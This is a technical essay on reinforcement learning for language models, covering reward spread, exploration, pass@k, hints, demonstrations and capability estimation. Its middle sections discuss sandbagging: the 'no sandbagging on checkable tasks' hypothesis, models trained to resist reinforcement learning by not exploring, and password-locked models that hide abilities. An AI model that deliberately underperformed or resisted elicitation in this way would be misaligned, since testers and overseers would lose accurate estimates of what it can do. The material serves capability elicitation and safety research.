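In their main experiment, the researchers used a strong reward model as a proxy for true quality. They trained five weaker reward models to imitate it and made a sixth by compressing the strong model's scores without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but its variance was 0.111. The imitation with the highest variance, 0.630, correctly ranked only 66% of pairs of the language model's own outputs. After one round of training on the prompts, the language model had improved more under the less accurate reward models than under the perfectly accurate one. The gain in true quality had a correlation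 of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own outputs.

Six reward models are too few for precise correlations, and the researchers had built one of them to be accurate and slow. The lead may also not last, because with longer training the gain from an imperfect reward levels off sooner and can reverse as the model learns to exploit the reward's errors. Still, the result shows that developers can't predict from rater accuracy alone whether training will work. The same reward model can give one language model a large spread and another almost none, so developers have to measure the spread on the model they intend to train.

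A policy that starts with a good spread of outputs can also lose it. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied a policy whose best output scores 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all others −1. Suppose the best output starts at a probability of 1% and the mediocre one at 20%. Both score well above the average reward of −0.62, but each output's logit grows in proportion to its probability times its margin over that average, so the mediocre output's logit grows more than 17 times as fast. The policy moves almost all its probability to the mediocre output, and progress stalls. Shang and colleagues proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough. Scoring the mediocre output at −1 prevents this stall.

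Something similar happened when they trained a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two instructions in each answer. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could teach the model only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct answers could teach it both. Either scheme tended to work when the two instructions were about equally hard at the start, and half credit sometimes worked even when their difficulty differed a lot. A finely graded absolute score is therefore more useful to a reader than as a training reward, because in training it can reward the model for settling on a decent answer.

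### Checks to run before and during training

Three measurements show whether a model explores enough for a given reward. Each uses outputs sampled from the model under the same settings as in training.

The check that takes the least computation is to measure the share of prompts where all samples score alike. With right-or-wrong scores, if the model solves a prompt with probability p, all G samples score alike with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) measured this for Qwen3-1.7B on 37,970 mathematics problems and found that in 51.4% of them, all eight samples were right or all eight were wrong. Ordinary training on that collection would at first use about half its computation on groups that provide no learning signal. Training logs often record the complement, which *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines as the fraction of prompts with non-zero reward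 variance.

Developers should count all-right and all-wrong groups separately, because only the all-wrong ones suggest a lack of exploration. Both kinds can do some harm when training includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, because only that penalty then affects the group's update. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirmed this on 190 problems that were all right or all wrong across 512 samples. The penalty dominated the update, which mainly kept the model from changing.

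Graded scores rarely tie exactly, so the reward spread for each prompt is the more useful measurement. The 2023 experiments estimated it from ten outputs per prompt. A small spread is fine if the average reward is high, but if the average is low, the model will probably learn little from that prompt. Noise in the ratings can make the spread look larger than it is, so it helps to have the rater score some outputs twice. The spread also needs to be measured repeatedly, because it can collapse, as in the mediocre-output example, or recover. Koyluoglu cites a run in which about 20% of prompts went from no variance to some during training.

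A good spread of scores doesn't rule out the blind spot, because a model's outputs may vary between 0.5 and 0.6 while one worth 0.9 never appears. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, comes closest to detecting this. For a single problem it is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one sample is correct. Evaluators usually draw n samples, with n larger than k, and if c of them are correct, they estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. For graded scores, the equivalent is the best score among k samples. If that is still rising at large k, the model can produce better outputs than small training groups usually contain.

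| True success rate | Groups of 8 that are uniform | pass@32 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 66% | 81% | 100% |
| 1% | 92% | 28% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 3% | 23% |
| One in a million | 99.999% | 0.003% | 0.03% |

If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, most groups of eight samples will contain no correct solution, but a set of 256 will usually contain at least one. A success rate of one in a million would be too low to detect with any practical number of samples.

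In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a widely used set of mathematics problems, and the model solved fewer than half of them in 32 attempts each. It could probably solve some of the rest with more attempts, because a problem it solves 1% of the time still has about a 72% chance of producing 32 failures in a row. Output limits can also make problems look harder than they are, since the model may fail only because its answer was cut off. Qu and colleagues found that training usually overcomes this without special help. For their own set of hard problems, they therefore allowed answers twice as long and included only problems that the model failed 128 times. With ordinary reinforcement learning on that set, the model eventually earned some reward on about 6% of the problems.

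Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use large-k sampling to sort problems by the attempt on which the model first succeeds, averaged over three runs. Problems it solves on the first attempt are easy, those it first solves between attempts 33 and 256 are at the frontier, and those it fails 256 times are beyond it. A developer may need only larger groups or more steps for problems at the frontier, but choosing prompts well won't help with problems beyond it. Koyluoglu favoured prompts with a large expected spread, which raised accuracy after training from 41.6% to 42.9%, compared with 37.5% before training, but notes that no such method can create a gradient where the success rate is zero.

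### New abilities or sharper ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to do a task it never succeeds at before training. Some think this training only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already give, while others think it can teach new abilities. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a September 2025 survey, called the question open, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a February 2026 review, still called it unresolved.

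The usual test compares pass@k before and after training. If training only sharpens, the trained model should lead at k = 1 and lose its lead as k grows. Cai and colleagues report that Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025, and that the trained model sometimes ended up behind. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found it again in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), using Qwen3-4B on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8% but left pass@256 almost unchanged, at 61.6% before and 61.4% after.

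Part of that convergence could be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. In a second experiment in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues let the untrained model write the answers but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. The hybrid's pass@256 was 67.5%, clearly above the trained model's, though its lead over the untrained model could be chance. The trained model's token choices were evidently more useful than its own pass@256 suggested, but the researchers don't conclude that training created new lines of reasoning.

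Other evidence for sharpening comes from easier tasks. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. In another experiment, though, accuracy rose from 30% to 41% over 2,000 further steps after training had seemed to level off, which the paper describes as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that trained models could recall facts in one or two attempts that had taken 16 or 32 before training. Here too, their lead over the untrained models narrowed substantially by 256 attempts.

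Sharpening can also make a model lose answers. Raising the probability of common successes lowers that of rare ones, which may then never appear in a training group. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) concludes that the problems at risk are those a model can solve only through repeated sampling. The model may still have the ability, however. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, found that trained models had stopped starting certain kinds of solution but could still finish them. When the models were given the opening of such a solution, their completion rate rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. A developer who tracks only pass@1 would miss these losses.

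The best evidence for new abilities is *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). It used programming tasks on which no sampled program passed every test, so an all-or-nothing reward gave the model nothing to learn from. The researchers first rewarded the share of tests passed, then switched to rewarding only complete success. The rate of complete success stayed below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then climbed steeply, and pass@k ended nearly 100 percentage points higher than at the start. The partial credit used in the first stage can keep a model producing mediocre outputs, and the switch may have prevented that.

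Sharpening alone could produce a result that *KARL* (2026), a paper on training agents that search for information, takes as evidence of more than sharpening. After training, the agent's best of two attempts beat the original model's best of 16. If sharpening raised a model's success rate on a task from 5% to 50%, the model would solve the task within two attempts 75% of the time, compared with 56% within 16 attempts before training.

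*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) used a stricter test. It tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, and ordinary training made some of them solvable. The original model would have solved some of these by chance in a second round of sampling, since a problem with a 0.1% success rate goes unsolved in 256 attempts about three-quarters of the time. As training continued, losses on other problems increasingly offset the gains. The averages in Cai and colleagues also hide gains and losses. Across five models and three benchmarks, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, while adding a little guidance from a stronger model raised it by 9.8 points. But under ordinary training, Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 12% to 37%, a gain of about seven of the 30 problems, and a Llama model's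 score on a larger benchmark fell from 74% to 55%.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as impossible. A language model usually gives every possible text some probability, so in practice "new" means too rare to find in k attempts. Most of these experiments used small open models, and larger ones may behave differently. The February 2026 review reports a consensus that the outcome depends on how close a task is to the edge of the model's competence. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) supports this by proving that, in a simplified model, training succeeds if the right step starts with a high enough probability and otherwise can settle on a poor strategy. Someone using absolute rewards can reasonably expect large gains on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds. Gains are also possible on tasks where it has never succeeded, but they are too uncertain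 to rely on.

### Tasks whose success people can check

In the cases above, the model fails to explore because good outputs are rare, but a model might also avoid good outputs on purpose. This matters most to a tester who plans to train a model to find out whether it can do something dangerous.

An optimistic hypothesis in AI safety, called "no sandbagging on checkable tasks", is that if a model can do a task and people can check whether it has succeeded, existing training methods can almost always get it to do the task. The hypothesis excludes wildly superhuman systems. It also covers accidental underperformance, since a model may not know what it can do. For example, suppose the only way to make a blue banana appear on a certain computer's screen is to hack the computer. The tester doesn't know how to hack it but can easily look at the screen. If the model can make the banana appear, then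 under the hypothesis training can probably get it to do so, even if it would otherwise avoid it.

The main argument in favour is that the model already has the knowledge. Training only has to get the model to use it, and the check provides a reward that continues to encourage this.

The main objection is again the exploration problem. If the model deliberately fails every attempt, it keeps the probability of the better output close to zero. If the tester also doesn't know what a successful attempt looks like, there is never a success to reward. A weaker version of the hypothesis avoids this problem by covering only tasks that people can already do, because they can show the model a correct attempt and train it on that.

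One reply is that a model can't easily tell which tasks people are unable to demonstrate, especially when other AI systems help them. If it deliberately fails a task they can demonstrate, they may retrain it in ways it wanted to avoid, so holding back is risky. But then the reward alone would not be enough to bring out the ability. That would also depend on the model's uncertainty about what people can demonstrate, and a tester would have to predict how the model weighs the risk.

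*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers successfully trained models to resist reinforcement learning by not exploring. So if a tester sees zero successes in 256 attempts, followed by a flat reward curve, they can't tell from those results alone whether the model is unable to do the task or is avoiding it.

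## Supplying the better outputs a model does not try

A capability-relative reward can show that every sampled output falls short of what the model could achieve, but not what a better output would look like. That output, or some way of reaching it, has to come from outside the model's ordinary sampling.

### Penalizing every sample

In plain policy-gradient training, individual updates can be nonzero even when they average to zero. A penalty makes the sampled output less likely, but the lost probability goes mostly to outputs that were already likely, because the penalty raises each alternative's logit in proportion to that alternative's current probability. Suppose ten mediocre outputs each have a probability of about 10%, and a better output has a probability of one in a million. With a step size of 1, a reward of −0.3 for one mediocre output lowers its probability from 10% to 7.6% and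 raises each of the other nine to about 10.3%. The better output stays at about one in a million.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derived this rule for single tokens and tested penalties on real models. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems in several ways. In one run, they penalized wrong answers (−1) and ignored correct ones (0), which amounts to a capability-relative reward with the limit set at a correct answer. In another, they rewarded only correct answers, which is the absolute score.

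| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

The baseline proof shows that the two one-sided rewards have the same average update on fresh samples, yet their results differ. One likely reason is that the program made several updates from each batch. The later updates used slightly old outputs, for which the baseline does affect the average update. Penalties mostly preserved the variety that the untrained model already had. At pass@256 on AIME, the model trained with penalties solved only two more of the 30 problems than the untrained model, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalties refine existing knowledge instead of introducing new behaviour.

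The baseline can also change where training ends up when every sample is fresh. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied a policy choosing among three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting with a probability of about 0.6% on the best option. They used natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps after sampling a rare option, and compared two baselines that produce equally noisy updates. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the 0.7 option, while all 15 with the higher baseline reached the best one. A low baseline makes almost any sampled option more likely, so a few early samples can leave the policy stuck on a worse option. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the policy's average reward as the baseline can guarantee that this kind of training reaches the best option. But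 a policy with three options will soon sample them all, unlike a language model choosing among possible texts.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) later got less encouraging results from three language models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Penalty-only training produced the most phrases that had not appeared in earlier outputs, but it worked less well than using rewards and penalties together. It damaged one model's reasoning, and another model, Qwen3-8B-Base, ended up writing garbled text as probability kept moving from likely tokens to irrelevant ones.

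*NGRPO* (2025) adds a similar penalty to GRPO by including an imaginary output with the maximum score in each group. If eight real outputs all score 0 and the imaginary one scores 1, GRPO's formula gives each real output an advantage of about −0.35 instead of zero. The paper reports better exploration, but its method must limit the negative updates to keep training stable. A high capability estimate may therefore slow the loss of variety, which is useful when good outputs are uncommon, but it is unlikely to uncover an output that the model almost never produces.

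Other ways of encouraging variety have the same limitation. On problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times, Qu and colleagues tried a bonus for randomness and larger updates on rare successes. Neither made noticeably more problems solvable than ordinary training did, and both made the outputs increasingly random. Rewarding pass@k instead of single successes did worse than ordinary training. It gives some credit to wrong answers in groups that contain a correct one, which weakens the signal from rare successes.

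### Demonstrations

The most direct remedy is to train the model to reproduce a good output. Supervised fine-tuning raises log π(y | x) for the demonstration y, whether or not the model would ever have sampled it. In the earlier example with two answers, the gradient becomes 1 − p, where p is the probability of the better answer, instead of 0.3 · p(1 − p). When the better answer is rare, 1 − p is close to 1. With a step size of 1, raising its probability from one in a million to above 50% takes about 15 steps, compared with 3.3 million under reinforcement learning.

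A correct solution can still be bad training data. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on full human-written solutions to the hard problems, it solved 2.0% of them per attempt, while ordinary reinforcement learning reached 13.6%. Its score on AIME 2025 fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. They attribute this to the human solutions' style of reasoning, which is very different from the model's own. Long training made the model memorize the solutions, which left it with little variety to explore, while stopping early left it unable to write reliably in either style.

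A short round of demonstrations is still worth trying first, because it takes little work when a few good examples already exist. It is most promising when the model has the skill but doesn't use it, because the examples then only have to show what kind of output to produce. If the model still has to learn the reasoning, a few polished solutions are less likely to be enough.

### Hints during training

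A developer can also put part of a solution in the prompt and let the model write the rest. Qu and colleagues call their version privileged on-policy exploration (POPE). It works as follows:

1. For each hard problem, the developer takes a human-written solution and tries opening segments of increasing length.
2. The developer keeps the shortest segment that lets the untrained model succeed at least once. If none does, a random segment shorter than a quarter of the solution serves as the hint.
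3. The prompt instructs the model to study the partial solution and continue from where it stops.
4. Reinforcement learning runs on equal numbers of prompts with and without hints, using the ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

The model never trains on the human text as a target. It learns only from what it writes after reading the hint, so its own style of reasoning survives. This table shows the results on prompts without hints:

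| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning on human openings completed by the model | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% | 30.1% |

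HMMT is another American mathematics competition, usually harder than AIME. Ordinary reinforcement learning earned some reward on only about 6% of such problems during training, so it does better here than one might expect. Answers in these tests could be twice as long as in training, which may explain part of the difference. POPE's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning is small at pass@1 but almost ten points at pass@16, so hints mainly increased the number of problems the model can solve occasionally.

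The method mainly requires a written solution for every hard problem and enough sampling to choose each hint. Many mathematics datasets already include solutions, but datasets for most other kinds of task do not. Qu and colleagues also warn that a hint may not be enough when the model lacks the knowledge a task requires.

### Carrying the gains over to prompts without hints

A hint changes the task, so success with one may not lead to success without one. In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found that a model's average reward on hard problems from the MATH dataset rose from 0.091 with no hint to 0.790 with the full solution in the prompt. The model was not trained between the two measurements, and 0.790 is its success rate when it can read the answer.

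Qu and colleagues think POPE's gains carry over to attempts without hints because models that reason at length often revisit earlier steps. A model that restates or re-derives part of the hint also practises reaching that point by itself. Once it has learned to finish from there, an attempt without a hint only has to reach a similar point. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning the hint. The model then solved more problems with hints during training, but its pass@32 without hints was lower than under the normal instruction.

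Off-Context GRPO corrects for the hint directly. It weights what the model wrote by how likely the model would have been to write it without the hint. For a whole output, the weight is

π(y | x) / π(y | x with the hint)

If the model solves a problem with probability p without the hint and q with it, this multiplies the credit for successes by p/q on average and the penalty for failures by (1 − p)/(1 − q). For a problem with success rates of 0.091 without the hint and 0.790 with it, successes count 0.12 times as much and failures 4.3 times as much, so a success that the model copied from the hint gets little credit.

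An exact correction, however, makes the average update equal to the one without hints, which is almost zero for a problem that the model almost never solves. Hints would then only reduce the noise in estimating a tiny gradient. In practice, Agrawal and colleagues correct each token separately instead of multiplying the ratios across the whole output. Correcting by token usually discounts a long successful answer much less.

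For their main experiment, they chose 595 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed 64 times each. They divided each reference solution into five nested hints, from the first 20% to the whole solution, and used the shortest hint that produced a success in eight attempts. They compared their method with ordinary GRPO and their own implementation of POPE, then repeated the experiment with two smaller models. The table gives pass@1 without hints, first on the hard training problems and then averaged over three other sets of math problems.

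| Training | 7B: hard / other | 3B: hard / other | 1.5B: hard / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% / 26.8% | 0.3% / 22.0% | 1.2% / 17.2% |
| GRPO | 1.0% / 27.8% | 1.0% / 23.5% | 1.8% / 17.6% |
| POPE | 6.8% / 30.3% | 6.1% / 24.0% | 2.9% / 17.9% |
| Off-Context GRPO | 6.2% / 31.7% | 1.3% / 25.2% | 2.5% / 19.4% |

The correction gave the best average on the other problems for all three models. Two other methods that used hints without the correction scored below ordinary GRPO on both smaller models, which suggests that weaker models have more trouble carrying over what they learn with hints. On the hard problems, POPE did at least as well as the correction with all three models, and much better with the 3B model. This fits the drawback described above, since the correction gives little credit to successes that the model was unlikely to produce alone. The results for the smaller models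 come from single runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

A developer who needs a model to master particular hard tasks may therefore do better with uncorrected hints. Either way, the developer can tell whether the training worked only by testing the model on prompts without hints.

### Using hints before reinforcement learning

Another way to avoid the mismatch is to use hints only in a preparatory stage. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct part of a reference solution and asked it to reason through the problem from the beginning in its own way. They fine-tuned the model on the resulting solutions and on correct ones it had found unaided, then ran reinforcement learning as usual.

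The training data came from OmniMath, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned only on problems that the model solved in fewer than four of 16 attempts. On all three test sets, reinforcement learning improved scores faster and to a higher final level after this fine-tuning than without it. Fine-tuning only on the model's unaided successes also sped up early progress, but final scores were lower than with guided fine-tuning on every test set. On the hardest test set, they were also lower than with no fine-tuning.

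Training directly on the human solutions did much worse again, both before and after reinforcement learning. Qu and colleagues had also tried something close to the guided version, with poor results (last row of their table). Their training text began with the human's words and then switched to the model's, whereas in Wu and colleagues' version the model wrote the entire solution, which may be why it worked better.

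This approach needs a reference solution for each hard problem, extra sampling and one more round of fine-tuning. It leaves the reinforcement learning program unchanged, which makes it easier to adopt than giving hints during training.

### Moving from easy tasks to hard ones

If no solutions are available, a developer can start with easier tasks and hope that the skills carry over. Cai and colleagues explain that this works by producing more mixed groups, which are sets of attempts at a problem that include both successes and failures. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on a hard one from 0.1% to 5%, the share of groups of eight attempts that are mixed rises from about 1% to 34%. Reinforcement learning can then raise the success rate further.

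The order matters because mixing in easy problems can slow learning on hard ones. When Qu and colleagues trained on 256 hard problems alone, pass@1 on those problems was 13.6%. It fell to 8.2% when they added 256 easy problems and to 2.2% when they added 1,000, although scores on AIME 2025 rose. They attribute this to ray interference, in which training favours tasks that already earn reward, and the resulting changes to shared parameters slow progress on the others. In a small experiment with one easy and one hard problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one considerably, and a closely related one slowed it less.

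These experiments mixed easy and hard problems instead of moving from one difficulty to the next, so a well-designed sequence might still work. They suggest that the easier tasks should closely resemble the hard ones, and that the average score can rise without progress on the hard tasks. Hints largely prevented the interference, and POPE still reached 14.0% on the hard problems with 1,000 easy ones in the mixture.

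### A controlled test with hidden abilities

In the experiments so far, nobody knew for certain what the model could have achieved before training. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made sure they would know by training a strong model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows how much ability the model is hiding, and a training method passes if it recovers that score without the password.

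The main experiments covered programming, mathematics, critiques of faulty code, and multiple-choice questions. For the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information. Critiques never quite reached the level the model showed when given the password, perhaps because it struggled to imitate the reference critiques.

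Demonstrations from one area also unlocked the models' abilities in others, even when each area had its own password. Weak demonstrations recovered less of the models' ability. Training on answers from Llama-7B raised the models above Llama-7B's own level, but often left them well below what they could do with the password.

The researchers then tried rewards without demonstrations. In one method, expert iteration, they had the locked model write 640 answers, fine-tuned it on the best 64, and ran this cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and critiques. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, a small model so bad at mathematics that the imitation almost never produced a good solution to reward. Reinforcement learning recovered nothing useful when the locked model had learned to output random tokens.

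The same ability was therefore easy to recover with one example, but sometimes could not be recovered with rewards alone. The test may still make recovery look easier than it would be in practice. The researchers had trained the strong behaviour into the model directly, so it was probably easier to bring out than an ability that a model has to reason its way to. The weak model had also learned from the strong one's answers, so some traces of good performance remained for rewards to reinforce. In a separate toy experiment, models that were locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock.

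In a commentary on the results, Roger and Greenblatt note that a model deliberately underperforming might also influence what it learns from elicitation. Their password-locked models could not do this, so they warn that the reinforcement learning results may be considerably too optimistic. They still see the findings as moderate evidence that deliberately underperforming models would have difficulty hiding abilities on tasks like these.

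Later work has supported both the optimism about demonstrations and the caution about rewards. Demonstrations also succeeded in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, and Jang and colleagues produced the resistance to reinforcement learning that was only a possibility in 2024. If a tester suspects that a model is withholding effort, even one good demonstration may help more than a long training run with rewards alone.

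### When nobody can produce a better output

Sometimes no one can write a good demonstration or even a useful hint. An imperfect demonstration may still help, because it only has to get the model to succeed on some attempts. Roger and Greenblatt suggest training the model to imitate weak human attempts and then rewarding its better outputs. In the password experiments, models trained first on medium-quality demonstrations often reached high performance in fewer steps than models trained with rewards alone. People may also be able to demonstrate an easier task of the same kind, although this is less reliable. Demonstrations in one area unlocked other areas covered by the same locking process, but training on an area the process did not cover was not very effective.

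Some methods use failed outputs as a training signal. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) uses differences in the model's confidence among wrong answers, but gives these differences less weight than a real reward. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares the model's internal activity on correct and wrong answers before training, then ranks failed outputs by how closely they resemble the correct ones. This requires correct answers to other prompts. Both methods can separate outputs that an absolute score treats as equal, but neither checks whether the favoured output is better. A model could learn to look confident, or to resemble successful reasoning, without getting closer to a solution.

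Another option is to repair failed attempts. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes methods in which a language model reviews and corrects a failed attempt, and the model in training then learns from the corrected versions that pass validation. This takes extra computation and requires a reliable check. The reviewer must also be able to fix an attempt even though nobody could write a good one from scratch, which is most plausible when the errors are small and identifiable. If every attempt goes wrong from the start, developers will probably make more progress by breaking the task into smaller parts that people can demonstrate or check.

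## Estimating what the model could have achieved

A capability-relative score is only as accurate as its capability estimate. Evaluators can estimate capability in several ways, and the methods that use more resources usually come closer to the model's limit. Most methods are more likely to underestimate that limit than to overestimate it.

### The average of the model's own samples

The estimate that takes the least compute is the average score of several outputs the model samples for the same task, which GRPO already computes. If scores on a task have a standard deviation of 0.10, the average of eight samples has a standard error of about 0.035. Four times as many samples would halve the standard error.

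The main weakness of using a model's average score as the baseline is that it reflects what the model usually does, and more samples don't fix this. Comparing an output with the average can show that the output is unusually bad for that model. But if the model performs below its ability on every attempt, the average falls along with the scores, and the comparison doesn't show the shortfall.

### The best of n samples

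If a model solves a task with probability p, the best of n samples is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, as with pass@k. By this standard, a model that averages 5% on a task could achieve 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%, with 32 samples.

Someone still has to find the correct sample. Picking one of the 32 at random gives a correct answer 5% of the time, the same as sampling once. Picking the most common answer usually fails if the model gives some wrong answer much more often than the right one. An imperfect checker falls somewhere in between. Suppose it accepts a share τ of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, and the system returns one of the accepted answers at random. The chance that the returned answer is correct is

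(τp / a) · (1 − (1 − a)^n), where a = τp + f(1 − p)

Here a is the chance that the checker accepts any given sample.

| How the system chooses among 32 samples | Correct answers returned, at p = 5% |
|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 81% |
| Checker that accepts 90% of correct and 1% of wrong answers | 69% |
| Checker that accepts 90% of correct and 10% of wrong answers | 32% |
| Random choice | 5% |

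The checker in the third row would do no better with a million samples, because two-thirds of the answers it accepts are wrong. Running it again may not help much either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that a judge that accepts a wrong answer once tends to accept it again, and other judges tend to accept it too.

The best of 32 is therefore a fair standard only if someone can identify the best sample, which can be done by running a program against tests or checking a formal proof. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that drawing more samples is not enough, because it makes a good answer more likely to appear but no easier to identify. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that most domains have no sound checker. In those domains, a system may fall short of its best of 32 only because it failed to pick out an answer that nobody else could have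 picked out either. The standard suits many tests of dangerous abilities better, since an attacker can often see whether an attack has worked.

The best of n samples can also overestimate what the model could have achieved. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), sets of samples often contained the correct number, but a blinded audit found defensible reasoning behind only a small fraction of the selected correct answers. With graded scores, rater error can also make the best output look too good. If 32 outputs all deserve 0.60 and the rater's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest of the 32 ratings will be about 0.70 on average. Replacing the top output's rating with a second, independent one removes this bias.

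### A contest between two copies

Some outputs are easier to compare than to score. Suppose two research plans differ in quality by 0.03, and separate ratings are typically off by 0.10. The errors will hide the difference, but a judge who reads the plans side by side may still see which is better.

A comparison game turns such judgements into a training reward. Two agents, which can be copies of the same model, propose actions a and a′ for the same task. A judge gives a number C(a, a′), which is positive if a is better and negative if a′ is better. The first agent receives C(a, a′) and the second receives C(a′, a), which equals −C(a, a′), so their rewards sum to zero.

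At equilibrium, neither agent can raise its expected reward by changing how it chooses proposals. So neither agent proposes an option if it can think of another that would do better against anything its rival might propose, because switching would raise its reward. This holds even if the judge's preferences are inconsistent. A judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may lead the agents to alternate among the three, but they will still avoid a fourth option that does worse than A against every proposal.

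The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The judge's verdict reverses exactly when the two proposals swap places.
- The judge is right when the difference is obvious, and makes smaller errors when comparing similar proposals than when rating them separately.
- Training reaches the equilibrium.
- The agents actually explore the options they "could think of". If neither copy ever samples b, nothing in the game pushes them towards it.

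Two copies of the model tie at zero whether both hold back or both do their best, so the judge's scores alone don't show how capable the model is. Someone has to give the proposals an absolute score after training, and that score is an estimate of what the model can do under competitive pressure.

If the judge's number is the difference between two absolute scores, the rival's score is another baseline, so by the baseline proof the average update is the same as with absolute rewards. Any advantage of the contest must come from more reliable judgements.

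### Performance after elicitation

The simplest form of elicitation is to let the model work for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested between five and ten models on each of seven benchmarks, letting them process far more text than usual and submit answers repeatedly. Compared with the usual limits, this raised average scores by 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, which contains very hard mathematics problems, and by 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert-level questions. It added only 0.3 points on a medical benchmark and a software benchmark. The FrontierMath figure comes from just 12 problems, and the gain varied a lot between models.

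These scores counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, so they have the same recognition problem as the best of n. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they were not. To guard against luck, McFadyen and colleagues considered a task achievable for a model only if the model solved it in at least two of five separate runs.

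Another way to elicit a model's ability is to build a scaffold, a program that breaks up the task, prompts the model and combines its answers. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged 48.8% on four benchmarks without one. With the best scaffold, it beat the larger, unscaffolded GPT-5.4 on all four. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) concludes that published scores reflect both what a model can do and what its scaffold lets it do. If the scaffold contains part of the solution, the estimate describes the combined system and is too high for the model alone.

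Fine-tuning can also make the estimate too high by teaching the model something new. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, training on a single winning game of tic-tac-toe raised most models' scores to nearly 100%. Their opponent always played the same way, so they only had to repeat the winning moves.

### Related tasks and similar models

An evaluator can also predict a model's performance from other tasks. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty d and a sensitivity s. The predicted chance of success is

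1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − d)))

With θ = 1 and s = 1, a model should solve a task of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time and one of difficulty 3 about 12% of the time. Each new prediction takes almost no computation, but the evaluator first needs many results to fit these values. Gan, Liang and colleagues used 1,985 test items and twelve respondents in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (2026).

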